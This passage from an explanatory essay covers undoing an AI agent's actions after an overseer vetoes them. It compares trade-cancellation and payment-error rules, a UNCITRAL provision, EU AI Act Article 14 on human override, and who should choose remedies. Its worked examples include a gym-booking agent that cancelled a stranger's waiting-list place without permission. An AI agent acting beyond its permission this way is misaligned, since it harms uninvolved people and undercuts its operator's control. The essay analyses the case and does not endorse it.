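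Suppose the clinic's agent orders 40,000 boxes of gloves from a supplier that has always sold it 40 a month. The clinic had no reason to expect this and the supplier should have noticed, so the supplier can't insist on the order. But if the agent orders 60 boxes, the supplier has no reason to suspect anything, and the clinic has to take them. The second condition protects a supplier that has acted on the order in good faith, for example by turning away another customer.

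The glove deposit meets neither condition. Paying a deposit is normal for a purchasing agent, and supplier B couldn't have known that the manager would object. The provision is a remedy for bizarre behaviour, but most late vetoes concern actions that look normal from outside. The provision is also only a template, with no legal force until a country enacts it.

The four rules divide up the decision as follows:

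| Rule | Who may ask | Who decides | Deadline | Test | Who bears the cost of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's rule on erroneous trades | FINRA itself, or in some cases a broker | A FINRA officer | Generally 30 minutes | Distance from a reference price | The side that gained from the price |
| Regulation E | The consumer | The bank, then a court | 60 days from the statement | Whether an error occurred, such as an unauthorised transfer | Mostly the bank |
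| Section 10, individual's error | The individual who made the error | The parties, then a court | Promptly after learning of it | No chance to prevent or correct the error | The party whose system took the order |
| UNCITRAL's provision | The party whose system acted | The parties, then a court or arbitrator | None stated | Whether the action was unexpected and the other party should have known | The other party |

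All four tests concern the original transaction, not whether an overseer has since withdrawn approval. This is sensible, because otherwise no supplier could trust an agent's order until the customer's manager had read it. A late veto therefore binds the agent but not the people it has dealt with. These rules also deal mainly with the two sides of a transaction. The stranger at the gym had no transaction with Andrew, and would have to rely on the gym's membership terms or the general law on causing harm.

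### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. Two other requirements are directly relevant to vetoes. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

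Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Neither the clinic's purchasing agent nor a gym-booking assistant would ordinarily qualify. Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for the regulated products. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 move those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

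The requirement to reverse an *output* can be met without undoing its effects. Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant, the employer gives the job to someone else, and a reviewer then overturns the rejection. Changing "reject" to "accept" in the system satisfies the wording, but the job has already been filled. Article 14 leaves open whether the employer must interview the applicant for another post, who pays for the delay, and whether anybody has to tell the applicant. The Act also does not define a "safe state", which for a half-finished task like the glove order would have to mean more than halting.

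Article 86 of the Act also entitles affected people to an explanation of certain decisions based on listed high-risk systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. For some decisions made solely by automated means, the EU's data-protection law goes further and lets people obtain human intervention and contest the result. Neither guarantees that people will get their earlier position back, and a decision about a place on a gym's waiting list is unlikely to have significant enough effects to qualify.

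### Should the operator decide?

An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent. The simplest arrangement lets the operator choose the remedy, because the operator will have to pay if things go wrong. Knight, for example, bore the loss from its trades, so it had a strong reason to unwind them carefully, and other firms had a reason to check their own software. The SEC added to that pressure by penalising Knight for its inadequate controls. An operator can also act at once and usually knows more about the task than any outsider.

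The trouble is that liability makes an operator careful only about losses that somebody is likely to claim from it. Say a remedy costs the operator c, the stranger would otherwise lose L, and the chance of a successful claim is p. An operator that considers only its own costs will provide the remedy if

c < p × L

If the remedy costs $20, the lost place is worth $30 to the stranger and the chance of a claim, p, is 1%, the operator compares $20 with an expected claim cost of 30 cents and does nothing, even though the remedy is worth more than it costs. If nobody tells the stranger what happened, p is close to zero.

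It may also be unclear who is liable. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, said it could be the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or even the operator of the vulnerable booking system. An operator that does face a large bill may try to pass it on, as Knight apparently did when it wanted more trades cancelled. Liability is therefore a good reason to let operators decide about their own losses, but a poor reason to let them decide about losses that fall on other people.

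### Should affected people have a say?

Fairness is one reason to involve affected people, and another is that they know things the operator doesn't. The stranger may no longer want the class, or may have arranged a babysitter for it. No log records such facts, so an operator that doesn't ask will probably choose the wrong remedy.

Shi and DiFranzo use the term *contestability* for a route by which a person can challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review process does not count. Of the 63 public documents on agents that they audited, 30 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but only one clearly described such a route, and it was about AI design in general, not a working agent. Some systems may have routes that the documents leave out, but the findings suggest that developers know their agents affect third parties and seldom document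 what those people can do about it.

Shi and DiFranzo propose that an affected person may need only four pieces of information: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible, and a way to get it corrected. They also want each action to have an identifier that works outside the operator's systems. In the gym's case, the information could fit in a short message: "An automated assistant used by another member cancelled your place on Thursday's waiting list. It had no permission to do so. Reply to this message to get your place back." The gym could send it without revealing Andrew's name or his agent's log, which may expose other people's data.

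Notice has drawbacks, though. Nobody could have consulted the people behind 4 million trades before deciding which ones to cancel, and if a clinic wrote to everyone after every small correction, people would soon stop reading its messages. The right to object can also cause harm if it delays a remedy. If the member who took the free place at the gym can hold up the decision until the class begins, the stranger loses the place without a decision being made.

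Operators could avoid the delay by following FINRA's procedure, in which an officer decides first, the parties are then told, and the losing side can appeal. This works if the first decision is easy to reverse. If it isn't, the operator should ask the affected people beforehand, or use a temporary measure such as the empty place in the class. Notice could be limited to people who have lost something specific, which would include the stranger but not everyone who moved up the list.

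### When a neutral body should decide

Neither the operator nor the affected people can settle a dispute fairly when one person's remedy is another's loss. The stranger and the member who took the free place both have a reasonable claim to it, and asking them will show only that both want it. Stock exchanges have long faced the same problem, because cancelling a trade helps one side and hurts the other. They leave the decision to an official who has no stake in it and applies a published test.

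Most agents operate in places without such an official. A neutral body costs money, needs access to the records, and must act fast enough to matter, which is easier on a market with a single price feed than in a dispute between a clinic and two glove suppliers. Many losses are also too small to justify a hearing. Even a well-designed neutral process may favour speed over individual justice, as happened to the investors who overpaid because of Knight.

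The organisation that runs the shared system can often settle these disputes. A gym already decides who gets into a full class, an online marketplace rules on disputes between buyers and sellers, and a bank rules on disputed payments. The organisation has the records and can carry out its decision. It needs a rule written before the dispute, and someone else to hear the appeal when its own software contributed to the harm, as the gym's did.

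This arrangement would also limit what the clinic can ask for. If supplier A has given the clinic's old delivery slot to another customer, the clinic's manager may want it back and even offer to pay for it. But the manager has authority only over the clinic's agent and money. Supplier A decides whether the other customer has to move, under its contract with that customer, and should tell them about the request before they lose the slot.
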